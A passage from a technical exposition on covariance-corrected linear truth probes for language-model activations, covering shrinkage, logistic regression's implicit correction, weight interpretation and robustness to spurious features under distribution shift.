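Here λ is a weight between 0 and 1, not an eigenvalue, and tr S/d is the average variance per dimension. The scikit-learn documentation page *scikits.learn.covariance.LedoitWolf* gives the formula in this form. The corrected direction is Σ_λ⁻¹δ̂. At λ = 0 it is the LDA direction, if S has an inverse. At λ = 1, Σ_λ is a multiple of the identity, so the direction is the plain mean difference.

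Shrinkage keeps the axes of S but moves each eigenvalue ℓ closer to the average ℓ̄ by replacing it with (1 − λ)ℓ + λℓ̄. In the identity example with n = 5,000, a weight of λ = 0.1 changes the largest eigenvalue from 3.63 to 3.37 and the smallest from 0.009 to 0.108. The largest possible multiplier drops from 111 to about 9. The eigenvalues of the long axes, which are already estimated well in S, hardly change.

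Dividing the formula by 1 − λ shows that shrinkage gives the same direction as (S + cI)⁻¹δ̂ with c = λℓ̄/(1 − λ). Sadeghi and Becker used this form, and their near-best setting, c equal to the average variance, corresponds to λ = ½. The L2 penalty in logistic regression has a related effect.

Even moderate shrinkage removes the collapse at n = d. In the identity example with 4,096 statements, a closed formula in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* gives 88.9% for c = 0.1 and 95.1% for c = 1, where unregularized LDA is at chance. With the two-level spectrum of 1.9 and 0.1, again for n = 5,000, the same theory gives:

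| Shrinkage weight λ | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (LDA) | 82% |
| 0.05 | 92% |
| 0.17 | 90% |
| 0.50 | 82% |
| 1 (mean difference) | 74% |

A weight of 5% recovers more than half of the accuracy that LDA loses to estimation error. The paper's simulations show the same benefit with 500 examples in 500 dimensions, where the correlation between two coordinates decays with the distance between them. Unregularized LDA did poorly at every level of correlation. When neighbouring coordinates were highly correlated, mild regularization did well, and LDA could use the correlations only with a small positive c.

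How well shrinkage works depends on all the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, so the ratio of the largest to the smallest is not enough to predict it. In another of the paper's simulations, two covariance matrices had similar ratios, and the class means were placed so that an ideal probe would have a 1% error rate on both problems. Regularized LDA still did far worse on one than on the other.

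### Choosing the weight

Ledoit and Wolf choose λ to minimize the expected squared error of the matrix, added up over all its entries. Let α² be the squared distance between Σ and the nearest multiple of the identity, and β² the expected squared error of S. The best weight is

λ* = β² / (α² + β²).

If S is accurate, β² is small and there is little shrinkage. If Σ is close to a multiple of the identity, α² is small and nearly all the weight goes to the identity. α² and β² are unknown, but Ledoit and Wolf show how to estimate λ* from the data, and their estimate works as well as the true value when n and d are large. The method needs no labels beyond those used for centring, no validation set and no assumption that the data are Gaussian.

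But the weight that gives the most accurate matrix does not always give the most accurate probe. Squared error depends mostly on the large entries and eigenvalues, while LDA uses the reciprocals of the eigenvalues and so depends mostly on the small ones. In the identity example the same weight is best for both, because α² is zero, so λ* is 1 and the probe is the mean difference. In the two-level example α² is 0.81 and β² is about 0.82, so λ* is about 0.50. This weight halves the error of the matrix, but it also adds 0.5 to every shrunken eigenvalue when half the true ones are 0.1, which undoes most of the correction. The probe's accuracy is 82%, no better than unregularized LDA and 10 points below the accuracy with the best weight.

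*A Direct Approach to Sparse Discriminant Analysis in Ultra-high Dimensions* points out that a better estimate of Σ⁻¹ need not give a better classifier. This also applies to more refined estimators, such as the one in Ledoit and Wolf's *Quadratic Shrinkage for Large Covariance Matrices*. It keeps the axes of S and shrinks the reciprocals of its eigenvalues towards two targets, with weights that depend on d/n. This suits a probe better, since a probe uses the reciprocals, but the estimator still does not take the direction of δ into account.

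Jerome Friedman's regularized discriminant analysis (1989) instead chooses the amount of shrinkage that minimizes estimated classification error. One setting blends each class's covariance with the pooled covariance, and a second blends the result with a multiple of the identity. With full pooling, the classifier is linear and its direction is Σ_λ⁻¹δ̂. For a truth probe, this amounts to trying several values of λ and keeping the one that classifies held-out statements most accurately. Those statements have to resemble the ones the probe will later be used on.

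Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage remains popular because it needs no tuning. *LLM Self-Recognition* (Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder, 2026) used it in a probe that distinguishes a model's own news summaries from human ones. The probe's inputs were activations averaged over all tokens at a middle layer and then standardized, and it was trained on 80% of a dataset built from 8,192 articles. Without access to the prompt, it reached an AUROC between 0.986 and 0.9999 in four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The task was to detect authorship rather than truth. The paper doesn't compare the Ledoit–Wolf λ with other values, so the result shows that the default can work very well, but not that it was the best choice.

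### Computing the probe when n is below d

Shrinkage does not require anyone to build or invert a d × d matrix. Put the centred activations in an n × d matrix X, with one row per statement, so that S = XᵀX/(n − 2). The Woodbury identity, a standard rule for inverting a sum of matrices, gives

(S + cI)⁻¹δ̂ = (1/c) [ δ̂ − Xᵀ( XXᵀ + (n − 2)cI )⁻¹ Xδ̂ ].

The matrix XXᵀ holds the inner products between pairs of centred statements and is only n × n. The computation has four steps:

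1. Compute XXᵀ and add (n − 2)c to its diagonal.
2. Compute Xδ̂, a list of n numbers.
3. Solve the n × n linear system for these numbers.
4. Multiply the solution by Xᵀ and subtract the result from δ̂.

The factor 1/c does not change the direction. For 1,200 statements in 8,192 dimensions, solving the smaller system takes roughly 300 times less arithmetic.

The formula also shows that when n is below d, a very small c removes from δ̂ almost everything that lies along directions in which the training statements vary. What remains gives all the true training statements nearly one score and all the false ones nearly another. The separation on the training data is therefore enormous whether or not the probe has found a real difference between true and false statements, which can only be checked on held-out statements.

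### Diagonal correction

Diagonal correction uses the variances of the coordinates and ignores their covariances. Its direction is diag(S)⁻¹δ̂, as in the independence rule. Standardizing each coordinate to variance 1 within the classes and then taking the mean difference gives the same probe. Diagonal correction requires only d variances instead of millions of covariances, and each variance is easy to estimate from a few hundred statements.

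Diagonal correction helps when a few coordinates have much larger variances than the rest, but it does not correct for a nuisance feature spread over many coordinates. In the two-dimensional example of the last section, δ was (2, 0). Diagonal correction rescales the first coordinate and leaves the second at zero, so the direction is still the same as δ and the accuracy stays at 77.9%, compared with 94.8% for the full correction. Even with known parameters, diagonal correction matches LDA only if the eigenvector condition of the last section holds for the standardized coordinates. In a theoretical example from Fan and colleagues, LDA on 10 or 20 selected coordinates did better than the independence rule on all of them.

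Ardoin and colleagues combined the two methods by standardizing before shrinkage. In the original coordinates, this replaces S with (1 − λ)S + λ diag(S), so increasing λ moves the probe towards the diagonal correction instead of the plain mean difference. The diagonal correction is often a more sensible endpoint, because a multiple of the identity is a poor approximation to Σ if the coordinates have very different scales.

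### Keeping only the leading principal components

Another way to make S invertible is to reduce the number of dimensions first, by applying LDA only to each activation's coordinates along the k directions of greatest variance (the leading principal components). With k = 100 and n = 1,200, the factor √(1 − k/n) is 0.96, so estimating the covariance loses very little of the separation available in those 100 dimensions.

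Keeping only the leading principal components may discard the truth signal, since they are ranked by variance without regard to the labels. In the two-dimensional example, keeping only the longer axis of Σ would reduce the squared separation from 10.58 to 0.34 and give an accuracy of 61%, well below the uncorrected probe's 77.9%. A small k could do similar damage in the varied data of Ying and colleagues, where true and false statements mix along the leading components. Two components may be enough in tightly templated datasets such as Marks and Tegmark's.

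Shrinkage limits the weight that a low-variance direction can get without forcing it to zero, as reduction to k components does for every direction outside those components.

### What real activations look like

The top hundred or so principal components would not necessarily capture everything of interest, even though Ying and colleagues report an effective dimensionality of fewer than 100 in their main text. A common measure of effective dimensionality is the participation ratio, the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a set of eight direction vectors and explains that it equals the full number of directions when all matter equally and approaches 1 when a single direction dominates. The ratio measures how concentrated the variance is, but not which directions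 carry the truth signal.

Some evidence suggests that concepts related to truth can lie in low-variance directions. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) applied LDA to sycophancy, a model's tendency to give in to a user who pushes back. In the final layer of Gemma-3-12B, the LDA direction held 0.1% of the total variance, while the largest remaining component held 46.6%. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, the LDA direction held 84.7%.

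These percentages may partly reflect estimation error. Baez and colleagues had 1,000 examples of each of two kinds of sycophancy, in about 4,000 dimensions, and they mention neither shrinkage nor a held-out test for LDA. Their LDA separations were 9.36 for Gemma and 6.44 for Llama. Their logistic regression probes, tested on held-out examples of the kind of sycophancy they were trained on, had AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.98, which correspond to separations of about 1.9 to 2.9 if the scores are Gaussian. Overfitted LDA would produce inflated separations like 9.36 and 6.44, and it also tends to favour directions with little variance in the sample.

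Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 8,192 axes have variance 100 and the other 8,142 have variance 0.1. The participation ratio is then 68, consistent with the figure of fewer than 100. If the class means differ by 1 along a single low-variance axis, truth accounts for less than 0.01% of the total variance, but an ideal probe still reaches 94% accuracy. The 50 leading components contain 86% of the variance but none of the truth signal.

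With 1,200 independently drawn statements, the plain mean difference is also at chance, at 50.5%, even though the true δ lies along an axis of Σ and needs no correction. The estimate δ̂ fails because random differences between the true and false samples along the 50 long axes affect the score much more than the truth signal does. Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage would use a weight of about 5% here, and its accuracy would be about 75% according to the large-dimension approximation. A regularized correction therefore also suppresses sampling error in the mean difference along the noisiest axes, an effect that the theory with known means leaves out.

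Dataset design can suppress much of the same error. If every true statement has a false partner on the same topic, as in Marks and Tegmark's "cities" data, the topic contributes almost equally to both class averages, so subtracting one from the other mostly cancels it. The mean difference is then much more accurate than the formulas for independent statements imply, and shrinkage does less to reduce its error.

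## How logistic regression makes its own covariance correction

Many truth probes are trained with logistic regression, without an explicit estimate of Σ. Logistic regression adjusts the probe's weights until the predicted probabilities match the labels on a set of activations as well as possible. The fitted weights still contain a covariance correction, whose strength depends on the amount of data, the penalty on large weights, and how long the fit runs.

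Logistic regression predicts that the statement with activation x is true with probability p(x) = logistic(wᵀx + b). The loss on a training statement is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, and fitting chooses w and b to minimize the average loss.

### With unlimited data

Suppose both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance Σ. By Bayes' rule, the true log odds are δᵀΣ⁻¹x plus a constant. Logistic regression can represent this function exactly by setting w = Σ⁻¹δ. Its average loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, so with unlimited data the fitted w matches Σ⁻¹δ in both direction and length.

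The direction does not depend on the choice of loss. With balanced classes and centred data, we can flip the sign of the score for false statements so that a high value always means a correct answer. This signed score is Gaussian with mean ½wᵀδ and variance wᵀΣw. At a fixed variance, any loss that falls as the signed score rises also falls on average as the gap wᵀδ grows. The best direction is therefore Σ⁻¹δ, which has the largest gap for its variance. Lee and Wang, in *Does Modeling Lead to More Accurate Classification?*, derive the same direction for the losses used in support vector machines and boosting.

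LDA and logistic regression can disagree when the classes have different covariances or irregular shapes. LDA still uses only the class means and the pooled covariance. Logistic regression depends mostly on the statements near its decision boundary, because a statement it already labels correctly with high confidence adds almost nothing to the loss.

The gradient of the loss shows where the correction comes from. Let q be the average probability that the model gives to the wrong label, and v the average of p(1 − p). For balanced, centred Gaussian classes, integration by parts gives

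gradient = vΣw − ½qδ.

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the second term pulls the weights towards δ. The first term shrinks them, most strongly along the directions where the activations vary most. The two terms cancel when w is a multiple of Σ⁻¹δ. Σ enters through the errors that the current weights make, without any step computing a covariance matrix.

### Theorem F.1

Marks and Tegmark state the equivalence as Theorem F.1 in an appendix, but they restrict w to unit length. (The printed theorem also minimizes the log-likelihood, which should be maximized.) Their proof whitens the data, solves the easier problem in the new coordinates, and transforms back. But whitening turns the sphere of unit-length weights into an ellipsoid, and they still treat it as a sphere.

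With the constraint in place, a Lagrange multiplier ν adds a term νw to the gradient. Setting the sum to zero gives

w ∝ (Σ + (ν/v)I)⁻¹δ.

If the unconstrained solution Σ⁻¹δ is longer than 1, ν is positive and the constraint gives a shrunken direction between δ and Σ⁻¹δ. In the two-dimensional example with δ = (2, 0), the unconstrained solution has length 6.4. Holding the weights to unit length reduces their angle with δ from 34 to 27 degrees and lowers accuracy from 94.8% to 92.8%.

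If Σ⁻¹δ is shorter than 1, ν is negative and the direction goes slightly past Σ⁻¹δ. Multiplying every activation in the example by 10 causes this, so the constrained answer depends on the units of the data. The theorem holds as stated only in special cases, such as when δ is an eigenvector of Σ or when Σ⁻¹δ has length 1. Removing the constraint makes the theorem correct, and ordinary logistic regression has no such constraint.

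### The path from δ to Σ⁻¹δ

Gradient descent usually starts from zero weights. Every prediction is then ½, and the gradient on balanced data is −¼δ, where δ is the mean difference. The first step therefore goes exactly along δ, for any distribution of activations.

In the example, this first step puts no weight on the second coordinate, whose average is the same for true and false statements. But the resulting probe's errors are related to that coordinate. True statements that score too low tend to have a low value of the nuisance feature, and so a low second coordinate, while false statements that score too high tend to have a high second coordinate. A negative weight on the second coordinate reduces both kinds of error, so the second step adds one. With steps of size 1, the direction is 16 degrees from δ after the second step and 23 degrees after the third, and accuracy rises from 77.9%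 to 87% and then 91%.

The weights settle fastest along the axes with the most variance. Along an axis with variance λ, the opposing term vΣw grows in proportion to λ, so it soon balances δ when λ is large. When λ is small, the weight has to keep growing for much longer. Larger steps would make the fit unstable along the highest-variance axis. If the variances differ by a factor of 10,000, the lowest-variance axes may need tens of thousands of steps. Stopping early therefore gives a partial correction, in which the weights on the highest-variance axes are already limited but those on the low-variance axes have not reached their full size.

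All this applies to plain gradient descent. Newton's method instead divides each step by the curvature of the loss. At zero weights the curvature is one quarter of the total covariance, so the first Newton step is the inverse total covariance times δ, which is already the LDA direction. After the same small number of steps, gradient descent can therefore return a probe near δ while Newton's method returns one near the LDA direction.

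### What the L2 penalty does

Most fits also include an L2 penalty, which adds ½α|w|² to the average loss to discourage large weights. On balanced Gaussian data with unlimited examples, the best weights then satisfy

w ∝ (Σ + cI)⁻¹δ, with c = α/v.

This is the direction of LDA with shrinkage towards the identity, with more shrinkage for a stronger penalty. In the two-dimensional example:

| Penalty α | Equivalent c | Angle from δ | Accuracy |
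| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 40 | 3° | 79.1% |
| 1 | 4.2 | 15° | 86.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 29° | 93.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 33° | 94.8% |
| 0 | 0 | 34° | 94.8% |

The right α depends on the scale of the activations, because the strength of the correction depends on the size of c relative to the variances in Σ. The same α gives a stronger correction in layers with larger activations. In many programs, the user instead sets a constant C that multiplies the summed loss. Then α = 1/(nC), so at a fixed C the correction also gets stronger as the number of statements n grows. Results from different layers or datasets at one fixed setting may therefore differ partly because the amount of covariance correction differs.

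For least squares, the match with shrinkage is exact in any sample. Code true as +1 and false as −1, and fit these labels by linear regression with an intercept and a penalty c|w|² added to the mean squared error. If the classes are equally large, the solution satisfies

(S + ¼δ̂δ̂ᵀ + cI)w = ½δ̂,

where S is the pooled within-class covariance with a divisor of n. The product δ̂ᵀw is a single number, so moving that term to the right-hand side leaves

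(S + cI)w = (½ − ¼δ̂ᵀw)δ̂.

The right-hand side is a multiple of δ̂, so w is a multiple of (S + cI)⁻¹δ̂. Unequal class sizes change only the constants. The result requires no assumption about the shape of the data, and c can be zero if S has an inverse. Ridge regression on ±1 labels is therefore a convenient way to compute LDA with shrinkage, although the threshold may need a separate adjustment.

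Penalized logistic regression matches this family only approximately in a finite sample, because it gives some statements more influence than others. Unlike logistic regression, least squares penalizes a true statement for scoring 5 when its target is 1.

### When a probe can separate the training data perfectly

The results for unlimited Gaussian data assume that the classes overlap. Truth datasets often have fewer statements than the activations have dimensions, and then the classes usually don't overlap in the training data. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) shows that this is because some weight vector reproduces every label exactly if the matrix of inner products between statements is invertible. This would be true even if the labels were random.

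On separable data, unpenalized logistic regression has no finite solution. Once every statement is on the correct side of the boundary, doubling the weights lowers the loss further, so the length of w grows without limit. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove that the direction of w still converges to the maximum-margin direction, which makes the distance from the boundary to the closest training statement as large as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) restates the result for losses with exponential tails, including the logistic loss.

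Eventually only the statements nearest the boundary matter, because a correctly labelled statement's effect on the weights shrinks roughly as e⁻ˢ, where s is its signed score. A statement with a score of 10 has about 7 times the effect of one with a score of 12. After the weights double, the scores are 20 and 24 and the ratio is about 55.

Soudry and colleagues also show that convergence is very slow. The length of w grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, and its direction converges at a similar pace. A real fit usually stops well before the limit, so in high dimensions the resulting probe depends heavily on the stopping rule and the penalty. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the fitted direction also approaches the maximum-margin direction.

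Marks and Tegmark use the maximum-margin result to explain why logistic regression misses the truth direction in their picture, where a nuisance feature is not perpendicular to truth. Logistic regression tilts the probe away from the nuisance, as Σ⁻¹δ does. But the two directions generally differ, because Σ⁻¹δ depends on averages over all the statements, while a single odd or mislabelled statement can substantially change the maximum-margin direction.

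The maximum-margin and LDA directions agree in one case, when all the training statements end up equally close to the boundary. The maximum-margin weights are then the smallest weights that reproduce the ±1 labels exactly. Ridge regression approaches the same weights as its penalty goes to zero, so their direction is also that of LDA with a tiny multiple of the identity added to S. Statements can end up equally close to the boundary when dimensions far outnumber statements and the centred activations are nearly perpendicular to each other. This is probably uncommon for truth probes, because language-model activations concentrate most of their variance in a small number of directions.

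### Weights on coordinates that carry no signal

In the two-dimensional example, the fitted weights are proportional to (2.81, −1.92), although the probe uses the second coordinate only to cancel noise in the first. Anyone who took the weights to show where the model stores truth would wrongly conclude that both coordinates contain the signal.

In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned brain researchers not to assume that a channel with a large weight carries information about the class. In one example, two measurement channels have class means of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0) and a shared covariance of [[1.02, −0.30], [−0.30, 0.15]]. The LDA weights are proportional to (1, 2), so the channel with no information about the class gets twice the weight of the informative one. A surgeon who used such weights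 to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

Haufe and colleagues therefore convert the weights (the filter) back into the pattern, which for a single score wᵀx is

a = Σₓw / (wᵀΣₓw),

where Σₓ is the total covariance of the data. Up to scale, each entry of a is the covariance between one coordinate and the score. In the truth example, Σₓ is [[2.69, 1.92], [1.92, 2.81]]. Multiplying it by (2.81, −1.92) gives (3.87, 0), which correctly places the whole signal in the first coordinate.

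Haufe and colleagues tested the formula in simulations with 64 channels and 1,000 samples per dataset. The signal made up 10% of the measurements, a distractor 60% and noise 30%. The correlation between the fitted weights and the true signal pattern was 0.44 without a penalty and 0.76 with an L2 penalty. The higher figure is expected, since an L2 penalty pulls the weights towards δ. But the penalized weights were still large in a corner of the grid that contained only the distractor. The recovered patterns had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true pattern and varied much less between datasets than the weights did. Two truth probes can therefore have quite different weights for the same underlying signal if the nuisance features in their training data differ.

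For LDA and unpenalized least squares, the recovered pattern is always proportional to δ̂, so anyone who wants the pattern can subtract the class means and skip the classifier. For a shrunken probe (Σ + cI)⁻¹δ on unlimited Gaussian data, the formula returns a distorted δ in which the component along an axis with variance λ is multiplied by λ/(λ + c), apart from a small added term along δ itself. If truth lies mostly along low-variance axes, a pattern recovered from a heavily penalized probe will understate it there.

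The distinction also matters when a probe's direction is added to the activations to change the model's answers. When Marks and Tegmark did this in LLaMA-2-13B with probes trained on "cities", shifting false statements along δ achieved 77% of the change needed to make the model treat them like true ones, compared with 13% for the logistic regression direction. One would expect this gap if much of the logistic direction serves to cancel noise. But in LLaMA-2-70B the figures were 58% and 55%, so the large gap does not hold for every model.

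### Shuffling the coordinates

Another idea for recovering the truth direction is to shuffle the data before fitting. This procedure randomly reorders each coordinate independently across the statements in a class, so each artificial activation combines coordinates from many statements. The class means stay the same and the correlations disappear. Logistic regression then has no correlated noise to cancel, so one might expect it to return δ.

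It does so only in special cases. Shuffling removes the off-diagonal entries of Σ but leaves each coordinate's variance unchanged. Logistic regression on unlimited shuffled data therefore gives

w = diag(Σ)⁻¹δ,

which is the diagonal correction. This has the same direction as δ only if the variance is equal for all coordinates in which the class means differ. If δ = (1, 1) and the variances are 1 and 9, for example, the shuffled fit gives (1, 1/9), about 39 degrees away from δ.

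Subtracting the means is a simpler and exact way to find δ, but shuffling is still useful for measuring how much a probe gains from correlations between coordinates.

### How much data each method needs

LDA and logistic regression have the same target on Gaussian data, but they don't approach it equally fast. Bradley Efron compared them in 1975 for a fixed number of dimensions and a growing number of examples. His measure, relative efficiency, is the excess error of LDA over the ideal classifier divided by the excess error of logistic regression. Lee and Wang reproduce his values for balanced classes and add those for the support vector machine, which is a soft version of the maximum-margin classifier:

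| Separation Δ | Ideal accuracy | Logistic regression | Support vector machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 69% | 0.995 | 0.872 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.899 | 0.762 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.641 | 0.541 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.343 | 0.290 |

An efficiency of 0.343 means that logistic regression needs about 2.9 times as many statements as LDA to reach the same excess error. Its efficiency falls as the classes move apart because fewer statements lie near the boundary, and the rest hardly affect the fit. LDA uses every statement to estimate the means and the covariance.

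The absolute difference between the two methods is often small. With 100 dimensions, 1,200 statements and Δ = 3, the large-sample formula gives a loss of about 1.2 percentage points for LDA and 1.8 for logistic regression. Efron's comparison also favours LDA because the data satisfy LDA's assumptions exactly, and it does not cover cases with more dimensions than statements.

*On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) reports a result that seems much more favourable to methods that model the activations. In d dimensions, the paper's generative classifier needs on the order of log d examples to approach its own lowest achievable error, while logistic regression may need on the order of d. With 8,192 dimensions, that could mean dozens of statements for the generative classifier and thousands for logistic regression.

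The generative classifier in Ng and Jordan's comparison is naive Bayes, which for continuous data is the diagonal correction, so the log d result does not apply to full LDA. The result also requires further conditions, which hold, for example, when a fixed share of the coordinates differ between the classes and the coordinates are independent within each class. Naive Bayes can then do better than logistic regression on a small dataset. But in their analysis, logistic regression approaches the error of the best linear classifier, and the limiting error of naive Bayes is never lower than that. It may be much higher on activations with strongly correlated nuisance features.

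## Why the correction can help or hurt on new kinds of data

When someone applies a probe to a new kind of statement, the weights stay the same but the activations change. Write δ′ for the mean difference on the new data and Σ′ for the within-class covariance there. The separation becomes

D′(w) = wᵀδ′ / √(wᵀΣ′w).

The training data determine the probe w, and the new data determine the mean difference δ′ and covariance Σ′. The corrected probe Σ⁻¹δ is the best linear probe for the training data, but the best one for the new data is Σ′⁻¹δ′, which can point in a very different direction. Either the uncorrected probe δ or the corrected probe Σ⁻¹δ may be closer to Σ′⁻¹δ′.

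If the scores are Gaussian and the classes equally frequent, the AUROC on the new data is Φ(D′/√2). Ying and colleagues tested this formula on real activations in their paper on Mahalanobis cosine similarity. They trained logistic regression probes on one dataset, estimated δ′ and Σ′ from half of a second dataset, and measured the AUROC on the remaining half. Across 24 datasets on truthfulness, gender and general language tasks, most results lay close to the predicted curve, which has no fitted parameters.

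Accuracy is Φ(D′/2) if the two classes also have equal spread along w and the threshold is at the new midpoint. If D′ is negative, the probe does worse than chance.

### When the nuisance feature changes

In the earlier example, the class means were (1, 0) and (−1, 0), a nuisance feature moved the activations along (0.6, 0.8) with variance 4, and each coordinate had noise of variance 0.25. The corrected direction was (2.81, −1.92). Suppose the training statements are about cities and the nuisance feature is the part of the world they mention.

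Suppose we now apply both probes to statements about Spanish words, where the meaning of the word varies instead of geography. If this variation moves the activations along (0, 1) with variance 4, then Σ′ is diagonal with entries 0.25 and 4.25. The truth signal is unchanged, so δ′ = δ = (2, 0).

The plain probe reads only the first coordinate, which now has a standard deviation of 0.5. Its separation is 2/0.5 = 4. The corrected probe has a gap of 5.62 and a variance of 2.81² × 0.25 + 1.92² × 4.25 = 17.6, so its separation is only 1.34. The table gives the accuracies for this change and two others:

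| New data | Plain δ | Corrected Σ⁻¹δ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same as the training data | 77.9% | 94.8% |
| Old nuisance constant, new one along (0, 1) | 97.7% | 74.8% |
| Old nuisance constant, no new one | 97.7% | 95.1% |
| Old nuisance with four times the variance | 65.8% | 94.0% |

The corrected probe loses accuracy because the second coordinate, which it used to cancel the old nuisance, now brings in a new one. The disappearance of the old nuisance does not hurt it. In the last row, the old nuisance is still present but stronger, and the correction helps more on the new data than it did on the training data.

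A new nuisance with variance s along a unit vector v adds s(wᵀv)² to the variance of the score. The plain probe is therefore most sensitive to new variation along δ, and the corrected probe to new variation along Σ⁻¹δ. In thousands of dimensions, the corrected probe puts its largest weights on directions that varied little during training, so it transfers well only if those directions still vary little in the new data.

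There is little reason to expect the covariance of a narrow training set to match that of new data. Each of Marks and Tegmark's curated datasets follows one template on one topic, and the datasets differ greatly from one another. Within such a dataset, activations would hardly vary along a direction that encodes sentence length or grammatical tense, whether or not they vary along it elsewhere. When there are few statements, sampling error also makes the variance along some directions look smaller than it is.

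### When a spurious feature is consistent

In the examples so far, the mean difference stayed the same. It changes when the training data contain a spurious feature. Marks and Tegmark describe this with a feature f⁺ that correlates with truth on both datasets and a feature f⁻ that correlates with truth on the first dataset but has the opposite correlation on the second. Their example of f⁺ is truth itself, and their example of f⁻ is "close association", as between Beijing and China. Plain statements about cities are true when they pair closely associated places, and adding "not" makes those statements false.

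Suppose the first coordinate is the truth feature f⁺ and the second is the spurious feature f⁻. The training means are (1, 0.3) for true statements and (−1, −0.3) for false ones, and Σ is diagonal with variances 1 and 0.04. The means are 2 apart on the truth coordinate and only 0.6 apart on the spurious one. But the spurious coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.2, so its means are 3 standard deviations apart, compared with 2 for the truth coordinate.

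The plain probe has weights (2, 0.6) and the corrected probe has weights (2, 15). On the training distribution, the correction raises accuracy from 86% to 96%. On negated statements, the second coordinate of the means changes sign, so δ′ = (2, −0.6). This lowers the plain probe's accuracy to 82% and the corrected probe's to 24%. A probe that used only the truth coordinate would score 84% on both datasets.

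Fixed templates make this kind of failure more likely because they limit how much a spurious feature can vary within a class. One such feature is the probability of the text. Marks and Tegmark found that the log probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a statement correlates with truth at r = 0.95 on Spanish translations and at −0.89 on the same kind of statement negated with "not". When the classes are equally frequent, a correlation of r corresponds to a separation of 2r/√(1 − r²), so log probability alone has a separation of about 6.1 on the plain statements and −3.9 on the negated ones. If the activations encode log probability anywhere near as cleanly, a corrected probe trained only on plain statements will weight it heavily.

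Another possible confound is compliance with instructions. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) argue that many probe datasets tie truth to obedience, because models normally learn to be honest and lying breaks that rule. To reverse the relationship, they asked arithmetic questions and told the model to answer in, for example, square brackets. The correct answer then appeared in round brackets, breaking the instruction, while a wrong answer appeared in square brackets.

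On Llama-3.3-70B, eight of nine existing probes had an AUROC below 0.5 on this test, ranging from 0.03 to 0.39. The ninth scored 0.96, but on two of the paper's four other tests it usually ranked false answers above true ones. The experiment did not compare plain and corrected versions of the same probe, so it demonstrates the reversal but not the amplification. One of the eight was the difference between the activations for a "yes" and a "no" answer, with no covariance correction, and its AUROC was 0.05, so a mean difference can evidently pick up a spurious feature too.

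### When a spurious feature is noisy

Some spurious features differ on average between true and false statements but vary widely within each class. Text probability can behave this way in freely written responses. von Klinski and colleagues had models answer factual questions both as a normal assistant and as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The honest answers had a higher average log-likelihood, −1.68 compared with −3.35. But the false answer was more likely in about 17% of the pairs, and in 36% of the pairs for the flat-earther.

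They then placed both answers after the prompt that describes the character. The honest answer is now the less likely one, because it is out of character. A probe that relied on likelihood would lose accuracy or even rank the answers in reverse.

A numerical example can use the same covariance Σ as the worked example, with its nuisance of variance 4 along (0.6, 0.8), but now the nuisance is also correlated with truth. In the training data, it adds (0.6, 0.8) to the mean of the true statements and subtracts it from the mean of the false ones, so the means are (1.6, 0.8) and (−1.6, −0.8). In the new data the correlation reverses, and the means are (0.4, −0.8) for true statements and (−0.4, 0.8) for false ones.

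The plain direction is proportional to (2, 1). A step of length 1 along either the truth direction (1, 0) or the spurious direction (0.6, 0.8) changes its score by 2. When the spurious feature reverses, it cancels the truth signal exactly, and accuracy falls from 83% to 50%.

The corrected direction is proportional to (3.70, −2.15). The same step along the truth direction changes its score by 3.70, but a step along the spurious direction changes it by only 0.50. Its accuracy falls from 96% to 91%.

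The correction does this without using any information about which feature is spurious. The spurious feature's direction, (0.6, 0.8), is an eigenvector of Σ with variance 4.25, and the perpendicular axis has variance 0.25. The correction therefore divides the part of δ along the spurious feature by 4.25 and the rest by 0.25, a 17-fold difference. It would suppress a real truth feature just as strongly if that feature were equally noisy.

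### The role of within-class variance

Suppose truth and a spurious feature lie on separate, uncorrelated axes. Truth has a gap of a between the class means and a within-class variance of λₜ, while the spurious feature has a gap of b and a within-class variance of λₛ. The plain probe weights the two axes by a and b, and the corrected probe weights them by a/λₜ and b/λₛ. The correction therefore multiplies the spurious feature's weight relative to truth by λₜ/λₛ. This amplifies the spurious feature if it varies less than truth within each class and suppresses it if it varies more.

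If the spurious feature reverses in the new data, the gap between the average scores becomes

a² − b² for the plain probe, and

a²/λₜ − b²/λₛ for the corrected probe.

The plain probe keeps the right sign as long as the spurious feature has a smaller gap than the truth feature in the raw coordinates, so it fails when the spurious feature is large. The corrected probe keeps the right sign as long as the spurious feature's separation, b/√λₛ, is smaller than the truth feature's, a/√λₜ, so it fails when the spurious feature is more reliable in the training data.

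The next table takes the example with means (1, 0.3) and (−1, −0.3) and changes only the variance of the spurious coordinate. It gives the accuracy after the spurious feature reverses:

| Variance of the spurious coordinate | Plain δ | Corrected Σ⁻¹δ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.04 | 82% | 24% |
| 0.09 | 82% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 82% | 71% |
| 1 (same as truth) | 81% | 81% |
| 4 | 78% | 83% |
| 25 | 69% | 84% |

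The lines cross where the variances are equal. Below that point the correction hurts, and above it the correction helps.

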